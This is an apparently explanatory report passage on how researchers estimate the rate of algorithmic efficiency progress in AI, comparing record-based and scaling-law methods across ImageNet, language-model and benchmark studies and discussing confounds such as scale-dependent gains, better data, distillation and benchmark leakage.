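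*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a version that uses a tenth as much inference compute would save 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token but need an extra 9 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training. It would have to process between 50 trillion and 550 trillion tokens to save as much compute as the extra training used.

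A table of inference prices would show only the tenfold saving. With distillation, the small model's training compute is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model and generate its answers. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants cheap answers, but the price of running the finished model is a poor guide to what a developer with a small budget would need to build a comparable one.

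ARC Prize's rules don't limit the compute used to pre-train the models entrants build on, so the $0.02 entry for DeepSeek V4 Flash excludes everything spent before the test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a system whose cost includes training. He trained a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the benchmark's own puzzles with the test answers hidden. The whole run cost 67 cents, and the model scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles.

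## Estimating an efficiency trend from the entries

Researchers turn dated entries into a rate of progress in two main ways. In the record method, they fix a score and track the lowest compute any system has needed to reach it. In the scaling-law method, they take systems with many different scores and fit an equation that predicts a system's error from its compute and data. The equation includes a term that makes each unit of compute or data count for more every year.

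### Joining the records

In the record method, an analyst chooses a score threshold, sorts the entries that reach it by date, and keeps each one that used less compute than every earlier entry. The analyst then calculates the halving time from either the first and last records or a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the records' compute. In OpenAI's AlexNet series, where compute fell 44-fold, the two calculations give similar halving times, 15.4 months from the endpoints and about 16 from the fitted line.

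The method needs almost no assumptions about how AI systems behave, but it leaves most of the data unused. It excludes every system that misses the threshold or reaches it without beating the record.

A trend based on record-low compute figures is also sensitive to underestimates, which can set false records, whereas overestimates usually change nothing. Suppose ten models all needed the same compute, and Epoch AI's database records each with the error that its confidence labels allow. If the errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of ten "Confident" figures will typically be about a third of the true value, and the lowest of ten "Likely" figures about a ninth. The record would therefore fall as entries accumulated, even without any gain in efficiency.

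### Fitting a scaling law

The simplest scaling law with a term for progress is:

error = A / (C × e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^γ

C is training compute, Y is the publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference year. A is the error of a model trained with one unit of compute in the reference year, and γ sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. g is the yearly rate at which a unit of compute becomes more effective. The product in the outer brackets is effective compute.

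Two models have the same error if they have the same effective compute. As the exponential term grows, C can shrink in proportion, so the compute needed for any given error halves each time the exponential doubles:

halving time = ln 2 / g

Analysts regress the logarithm of the error on the date and the logarithm of compute. The coefficient on compute is γ and the coefficient on the date is γ × g, so dividing the date coefficient by the compute coefficient gives g. An error in the estimate of γ therefore leads directly to an error in the halving time.

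The following entries are invented:

| Model | Year | Compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2020 | 1 | 40% |
| Q | 2020 | 16 | 20% |
| R | 2022 | 1 | 20% |
| S | 2022 | 16 | 10% |

With a threshold of 20% error, Q sets the record in 2020 with 16 units and R breaks it in 2022 with one. That is a 16-fold reduction, or four halvings, in 24 months, so the halving time is six months.

The scaling law gives the same answer. P and Q date from the same year, and 16 times the compute halves the error, so γ is ln 2 / ln 16, or 0.25. Q and S used the same compute, and two years of progress halved the error. Two years of progress therefore reduced the error as much as 16 times the compute would, so g is ln 16 / 2, or 1.39. The halving time is ln 2 / 1.39, or half a year.

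The two methods give different results if nobody trains R, which is likely when developers prefer to build large models. S reaches 20% error easily but uses as much compute as Q, so the record stays at 16 units and the record method shows no progress. The scaling law still gives six months, because P, Q and S are enough to determine its three unknowns. But the fit uses all three entries, so none is left to test whether the curve has the right shape. If R would really have had an error of 30%, the six-month estimate would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the data.

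### ImageNet classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the scaling-law method to 124 ImageNet classifiers, extending the data that Thompson and colleagues had collected. They used at most three networks from each paper and left out those designed by automated search, which rules out EfficientNet-b0, the last record holder in OpenAI's file. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so their equation passes compute and data through an S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and multiplies the results:

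accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

d = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy. Compute and the number of training images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The equation then predicts an accuracy of 61%, close to the true 63%.

The two coefficients in the line for c give a halving time of ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's published figure of nine months is the average from refitting the equation to random resamples of the data. In 2% to 5% of resamples, depending on the equation, the fit produced a very different solution, so the ends of their 95% interval, 4 and 25 months, are uncertain.

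To divide the credit for higher accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu start from an early network and change its year, compute and data to those of a later one, one at a time. The gain from each change depends on the order, so they average over all six possible orders. Game theorists call the results Shapley values. Four of their eleven comparisons show the range:

| Earlier network | Later network | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
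|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The plain average of all eleven comparisons is 43% compute, 41% algorithms and 17% data. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, when researchers were still training on the same 1.28 million images.

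The same equation is the basis of Erdil and Besiroglu's objection to the record method, which is that the choice of threshold can change the result about tenfold. σ(c) can't exceed 1 however much compute a network has, so the network's accuracy can't exceed σ(d). For a 2012 network trained on ImageNet's own images, that limit is 85.6%.

For scores up to 84%, the published coefficients nearly reproduce the halving times in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix. At 88%, where they report 0.67 months, the calculation fails because the ceiling doesn't reach 88% until 2023. This implies that no earlier network trained only on ImageNet's pictures could reach that score with any amount of compute. The ceiling rises only because of the coefficient 0.019, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

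The objection is therefore correct in principle, but the tenfold variation comes almost entirely from a score that is unreachable under their own equation. Threshold dependence may also partly reflect a real difference rather than a fault of the record method. If the compute needed for hard scores falls faster than the compute needed for easy ones, a single halving time hides that difference.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

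Ho and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2024. They collected over 400 models tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 231 had the test score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data they needed. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

The score is the model's loss in predicting the next token. Their main equation treats model size and training data separately:

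loss = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B set the size of the errors from too small a model and too little data, and each takes a different value for each text collection. The exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink. The rates a and b are how much more effective parameters and tokens become each year. Scaling laws usually also include a constant for the error that no model can avoid, but the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely, and including it hardly changed the halving times.

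By the rule of six, compute is proportional to N × D, so its value grows at the sum of the two rates:

halving time = ln 2 / (a + b)

The preprint's coefficients give a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.90, so each year a parameter became only about 6% more effective, while a training token became about 2.5 times as effective. The halving time is ln 2 / (a + b) = ln 2 / 0.96 years, or 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4 months.

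Neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. In resamples where one was higher, the other was lower, so only their sum is reasonably certain. The equation also doesn't show whether tokens became more useful because of better methods or better text.

### Why the interval widened

The preprint gives a halving time of about 8 months with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The later version, for the NeurIPS conference, also gives about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22. Moving from 95% to 90% should have made the interval narrower. It widened because the headline figure now comes from many equations instead of one:

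| Version | Equations used | Median halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint (headline) | Preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Preprint | Ten best equations pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Conference | Preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Conference (headline) | Thirteen equations pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 |

The equations differ in which quantities they allow to improve and which constants they fit separately for each text collection. The preprint's pooled interval was already wide, but it was only a check on the main result. The conference version's pool also includes equations that predicted unseen models less well, which probably made its interval even wider.

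The pooled interval is the better headline figure, because nobody knows which equation is right. The case for the preferred equation also weakened between the preprint and the conference paper. Its squared error on held-out models was 0.0486 in the preprint, against 0.0485 for the best alternative, but 0.048 against 0.042 in the conference paper. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very short halving times at the fast end of the pooled interval. They label the interval 90% in the abstract but 95% in the results.

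The preprint's interval implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 each year. The conference version's interval implies a factor of 1.4 to about 130. Many readers still see only the preprint's narrower range. Epoch AI's summary gives 5 to 14 months, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 8.4 months with the preprint's interval.

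The difference grows quickly over time. At 7.5 months per halving, nine years of progress compound to a gain of about 22,000-fold, the figure Ho and colleagues give for 2014 to 2023. At 22.5 months, the gain is 28-fold. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any of their models. Gundlach and colleagues used experiments and published results to estimate the gains at small scales, and could account for less than 100-fold.

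Ho and colleagues also tried the record method on their data. In the preprint, the halving time was 5.9 months for models matching GPT-2, 6.9 for those matching Gopher (a large DeepMind model) and 14.9 for those matching Megatron-LM. In the conference version, two reference models gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. They did not use the method for their main estimate because so few later models had both a matching score and a known compute figure.

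In a Shapley analysis like the one for ImageNet, larger models and more data account for 60–95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5–40%. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed after a chosen year. Progress was usually slightly faster after that year, with a pronounced difference only for 2017, but the data were too sparse to determine whether progress had sped up.

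### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about the abilities that people now want from language models, and most newer benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. To get a longer series, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with this equation:

score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

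Each model has a single ability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope s. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The fit used 1,324 scores and included only models tested on at least four benchmarks.

The scale has no natural units, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%.

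Efficiency comes from a second equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. Leading models usually have both newer methods and more compute, which makes k hard to estimate across all models. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore estimated it within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, halving every 4.7 months.

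Each family had only four models, and they disagree. The k for Llama 2 is 0.20, which gives a yearly factor of 4, while the k for Llama 3.1 is 0.12, which gives 20. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. They tried several other approaches on much the same data:

| Approach | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
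| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Record method, ten bands of ability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The 2.7-fold estimate is probably too low, because estimating k from all models attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The first two rows exclude distilled models. Including them, along with a fourth family, lowers the estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold, a small change compared with the differences between approaches.

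The record method can give absurd estimates over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this gap between two companies' methods as one month of progress would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

### Catch-up progress

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, used the record method as his main approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He wanted to know how quickly others can match an ability with less compute once someone has reached it. He calls this catch-up and distinguishes it from how far better methods push the most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because developers can learn from a leading model's output or from knowing that its performance is possible.

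Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He set a threshold at every fifth point and fitted a line through the records at each:

| Index score | Records | First record | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 | 17-fold |
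| 40 | 6 | January 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August 2025 | 6-fold |

The median over all thresholds is 16-fold a year. Scher's higher figure of 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, is an average of the logarithms with weights that he chose by judgement. It depends heavily on the threshold of 45, where the fitted line falls about 330-fold in seven months, equivalent to 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out that threshold and keeping his other weights lowers the average to 25-fold.

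A commenter argued that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the claim was wrong but still preferred the median, because outliers affect it less.

Errors in the database had a larger effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold, largely because Epoch AI's figures for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, were wrong. He corrected the errors he found, but the record method will always select any remaining figures that are much too low as records.

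Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model generates long reasoning before answering, and Scher notes that it costs more to run despite being smaller. Higher inference compute therefore offsets some of the saving in training compute.

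### What each estimate holds fixed

| Estimate | Method | Held fixed | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Records | AlexNet's accuracy, training images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Scaling law | Effect of compute on accuracy, number of images | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Scaling law | Loss on three text collections | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
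| Ho and colleagues, conference | Thirteen scaling laws | Loss on three text collections | 2012–2023 | 3.0-fold (1.4 to 130) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scaling law | Ability on the joined scale, no distilled models | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Records | Index score | 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Timed contest runs | Loss, training data, model size | From 2024 | 1.6-fold |

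The estimates cover different periods, but they are also higher when fewer factors are held fixed. NanoGPT entrants must use the same text, so better data can't contribute to the 1.6-fold figure. Scher fixes only the index score, so better data, distillation and longer reasoning all count as progress. Estimating how soon a smaller developer could match today's leading models requires a broad measure like Scher's, while studying the value of new training methods requires a narrower one.

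Neither method consistently gives a faster trend. On the Wikipedia and Penn Treebank data, the conference version's record series gave halving times of 12 to 17 months, while the fitted equations gave 6 to 8 months. On the joined benchmarks, the median record series gave a faster trend than the main estimate, at 10-fold a year compared with 6-fold.

Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found that their ranges spanned 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess for all training, including the later stages that most estimates miss, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Scher's best guess for catch-up alone is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

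## What the trend estimates cannot separate

Collecting more entries wouldn't by itself bring these estimates together, because they also rest on assumptions about what the entries show. To get from dates, scores and compute figures to a rate of algorithmic progress, an analyst has to assume that:

1. the entries are comparable, so that developers working in the same year had equally good methods and tested their models in the same way
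2. the entries represent the field, including its cheap models as well as its famous ones
3. a given score reflects the same ability in every year
4. any improvement that compute doesn't explain comes from better algorithms

None of these is strictly true, but some departures matter much more than others. Differences in testing are probably a minor problem for language models. How a model splits text into tokens can change its score on the Wikipedia collections, for example, but Ho and colleagues got broadly the same results when they allowed for this.

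### When newer models are always larger

It is much harder to separate the effect of time from the effect of compute. The following entries are invented:

| Year | Compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 40% |
| 2021 | 4 | 20% |
| 2022 | 16 | 10% |

Each year compute quadruples and the error halves. Many values of γ, the exponent on compute in the simplest scaling law, fit these three models perfectly, each with its own rate of algorithmic progress:

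| γ | Effect of 4 times the compute | Yearly efficiency gain needed to explain the rest | Predicted error of a 2022 model with 1 unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Error falls by 50% | None | 40% |
| 0.25 | Error falls by 29% | 4-fold | 20% |
| 0.1 | Error falls by 13% | 256-fold | 13% |

The three explanations differ only in the last column. A result from one small model from 2022 could be enough to tell them apart, but results from a hundred more models on the same path of fourfold growth would not help.

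In a comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the post presenting Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet study, a reader suggested that the method works only because researchers use different amounts of compute in the same year, and that it couldn't work if date and compute were perfectly correlated. One of the two researchers confirmed this.

The variation is enough to estimate the main effects of time and compute, but not how they interact. The same reader asked whether compute and algorithms are substitutes, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. The author replied that their equation assumes they are, but that they hadn't inferred this from the data. He warned against using the equation for models with an unusual combination of compute, data and algorithms. The effect of data is even less certain, because more than half of the networks used the same training set.

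More models trained with unusually little compute for their year would help, but few developers train them. According to the author, methods designed for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and there is little demand for methods that work well with little compute. A database that favours notable models will also miss many small ones.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

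Even when an analyst finds a small 2022 model, its developer may not be typical. Suppose the true γ is 0.25 and the true efficiency gain is fourfold a year, so that an average developer would get an error of 20% from one unit of compute in 2022. If this developer's methods are a quarter as efficient as the average, the error will be 28%, and the analyst will calculate a yearly gain of 1.6-fold. If they are four times as efficient, the error will be 14%, and the calculated gain will be 64-fold.

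Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that such differences don't average out, because developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, an analyst will attribute some of the methods' benefit to the data, and the estimated rate of progress will be too low. If good methods lead developers to use less data, the estimate will be too high.

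Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the quality of methods and the amount of data gave an estimate of 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The exact estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, but their fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is another coefficient divided by this exponent, so Whitfill provisionally concludes that the fit overstates progress about ninefold. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to about six years.

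Six years is almost certainly too long, since small-scale retraining experiments and timed contests both suggest about a year and a half. Anson Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data, and Whitfill agrees that many things besides selection could explain it. Still, Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

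Differences between models are large enough to complicate the trend estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how efficiently individual models use compute after allowing for their date and developer. In one version of the analysis, a model at the 90th percentile was 186 times as efficient as one at the 10th, while the gain shared by the whole field was 11-fold. Errors in the compute figures may account for some of that spread.

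### Gains that grow with scale

The usual equations also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this after their ablations had explained less than a 10-fold gain, out of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. They trained three designs at many sizes on the same web text: an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a Transformer with four components changed back to their early forms. For each design, they fitted this curve:

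loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid on this text, and α sets how quickly the remaining loss shrinks as compute grows. The two Transformers had similar exponents, 0.093 for the modern one and 0.089 for the early one, so the gain from the newer components hardly depends on scale. The LSTM's exponent was lower, at 0.067, so on these curves the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

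Gundlach and colleagues found another gain that depends on scale in the way developers divide compute between model size and training data. The rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 made models grow much faster than their data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that the two should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from the published formulas, without training any models. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, the gains since 2012 are:

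| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes with the same effect at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference.

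If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of progress depends on which older method an analyst uses for comparison. They imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all with the same design. The models' efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no growth.

The long extrapolation makes the 3,360-fold total very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves stay fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where there are measurements. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract gives 6,930-fold, about twice the total in the revised paper. In all these versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

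Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a field that switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger would appear to have gained another factor of ten from better algorithms.

An analyst could avoid this error with enough small models from later years, because a small Transformer from 2025 would do no better than an identical one from 2018. The existing data don't settle the matter. In their preprint, Ho and colleagues tried three equations in which the exponents could differ or change over time. These explained 88–91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, compared with about 91% for the equation they preferred. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't check for scale dependence in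 their benchmark data because their starting models covered too narrow a range of compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much slower progress would look at a fixed compute budget. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it puts the doubling time at about 7 months with growing compute and 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The 13-month figure comes from spreading a 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 18 months.

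Forethought also thinks the paper may understate scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs double efficiency at every scale, but Forethought cites papers with two different estimates, a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both estimates, the gain grows with compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that a single efficiency multiplier is the wrong model. That claim is too strong, because their experiments used Transformers with at most 29 million parameters. Anson Ho finds scale dependence plausible but notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation for that improvement than scale dependence.

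### Better training data

Most of the estimates count any gain from better training text as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of newer text and newer recipes separately. They took seven published recipes for building and training a language model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. They then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes 3.7-fold.

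Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. But changing both recipe and text improved compute efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. The savings must overlap considerably, so we can't say exactly how much of the combined gain came from data.

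These results may not apply to large models. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit more from carefully selected text because they have little capacity, while large ones may do better with a bigger, less selective collection. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped at small budgets but did harm at large ones. Recipes may also matter more at scale, since many innovations exist mainly to keep very large training runs stable.

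Gundlach's comparison of GPT-2 with Karpathy's later versions shows that "better data" is hard to define. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the training tokens, and the largest with a quarter to a third. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 by repeating a small collection of text many times, while Karpathy used a larger collection once. Gundlach guesses that better text alone would have given a 2-fold to 4-fold gain, and that the rest came from using the text more sensibly.

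Byrnes gives a rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall in cost between GPT-2 and nanochat: 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from making better use of the chips. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence for that account.

### Imitation, leaked questions and training for the test

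Distillation can make a model's training methods look much more efficient than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. That is a 33-fold gain if only the final training run is counted, but including the compute used to train BERT, its teacher, raises the total to 103% of BERT's. The same problem arises when a small model trains on text generated by a large one.

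Distillation saves compute for developers who already have access to a stronger model. It doesn't help a developer trying to build the strongest model yet, because there is no stronger model to distill from. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate, although analysts can't always tell which models are distilled.

Leaked test questions have a similar effect on the figures without any gain in ability. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a benchmark, and a tenth of all the questions and answers were in its training data. Its score would rise from 50% to 55%. At the slope Denain found for GPQA Diamond, that looks like a 2.6-fold increase in training compute. Leakage can also create a trend, because only models trained after a benchmark appeared could have seen its questions.

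It is unclear how much leakage has distorted the published trends. ARC Prize's caution about its puzzles and METR's discarded speedrun results show that the risk is real, but they do not establish how large the effect is in a typical efficiency comparison.

Developers can also raise a score by training for a particular kind of test without ever seeing its questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a basic feature of the field, in which developers optimize the same measures that researchers use to judge progress. In the discussion of the ImageNet study, one author gave the example of networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images, which score lower on ImageNet but do better on other image tasks after some further training. He concluded that part of the progress on ImageNet is "overlearning", and that his method would count some of that overlearning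 as better algorithms.

Patel and Han's results show how much the choice of test can matter. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, seemed less useful than an older collection of web pages. Much of the Pile's content was of little help because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might well have ranked the two collections differently.

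The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea of how much tuning for one target can add. Its rate of improvement implies a 6.8-fold gain over four years, while Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predict only a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023. Gundlach thinks tuning for the contest explains some of the gap, but also that the experiments probably missed some real innovations. Epoch AI's Ho thinks training for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because some of the models' gains carry over to new tasks.

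### Compute outside the final pre-training run

After pre-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, a stage called post-training. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques improve performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks, though they also used more inference compute.

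Studies differ in whether they include gains from post-training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate excludes them by design. Estimates based on benchmark scores include some of them, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to count it properly. If a table records only pre-training compute, a model with compute-heavy post-training will look more efficient than it was.

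Developers also use compute to find better methods. A critic in the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argued that algorithmic progress is "just 'compute' in a trenchcoat", because researchers discover what works by running many experiments. On this view, the compute in the final run is only a lower bound on the compute the improvement required. Another participant replied that researchers mostly run small experiments and then extrapolate, so halting the largest runs wouldn't slow the search much. Someone responded that even modest experiments at a leading company use a huge amount of compute, and that researchers still have to check whether a method works at scale.

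Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers therefore can't find every useful method using little compute, although his remark doesn't show how much large experiments contribute overall.

The omission distorts a trend if experiments take up a growing share of compute. Suppose the compute for the final run falls 10-fold over a few years, from 10 units to 1. If the final run is 80% of total compute at first and 20% later (the cost shares estimated for Writer and IBM), the total compute needed to reach the score falls only 2.5-fold, from 12.5 units to 5.

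### Running the comparison in reverse

Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute new methods need to match an old score. The reverse test measures how much compute old methods would need to match a new score. Both tests would show the same gain if every improvement saved the same proportion of compute at all scales, but the reverse test will show a much larger gain if improvements save a larger proportion at larger scales.

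The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how much the two answers could differ. An LSTM would need about 6 times as much compute to match a modern Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP. To match one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run, it would need roughly 200,000 times as much, or 10^32 FLOP. Nobody can run that experiment, and the calculation extrapolates the curves so far that even its order of magnitude is doubtful.

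Hernandez and Brown had the reverse test in mind when they described effective compute as the compute needed to scale up 2012 models to the abilities of 2018. They suggested estimating it from scaling laws, because the actual training runs would often be too expensive. They also considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with far more compute. The closest practical version was to give the problem to physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing about modern machine learning, but that would also have been very expensive.

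Cost aside, an old method may never reach the new score. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives a 2012 network a ceiling of 85.6%, so the compute saving at any higher score is infinite. Researchers would also have to decide how much of the old method they could change. A much larger AlexNet would need new settings and probably more data, and each adjustment would make it less of a 2012 method.

The test is easier in fields where old programs still run unchanged. Ho and colleagues describe how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better software had helped about as much as better hardware.

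### Data that would tell the causes apart

To separate the effect of time from the effect of compute, analysts need a series of models of different sizes built with the same method, and a new series every year or two. Developers already train such series when they test a new method on small models before a large run. If they published the learning curves, anyone could see whether a new method shifts the whole curve or changes its slope.

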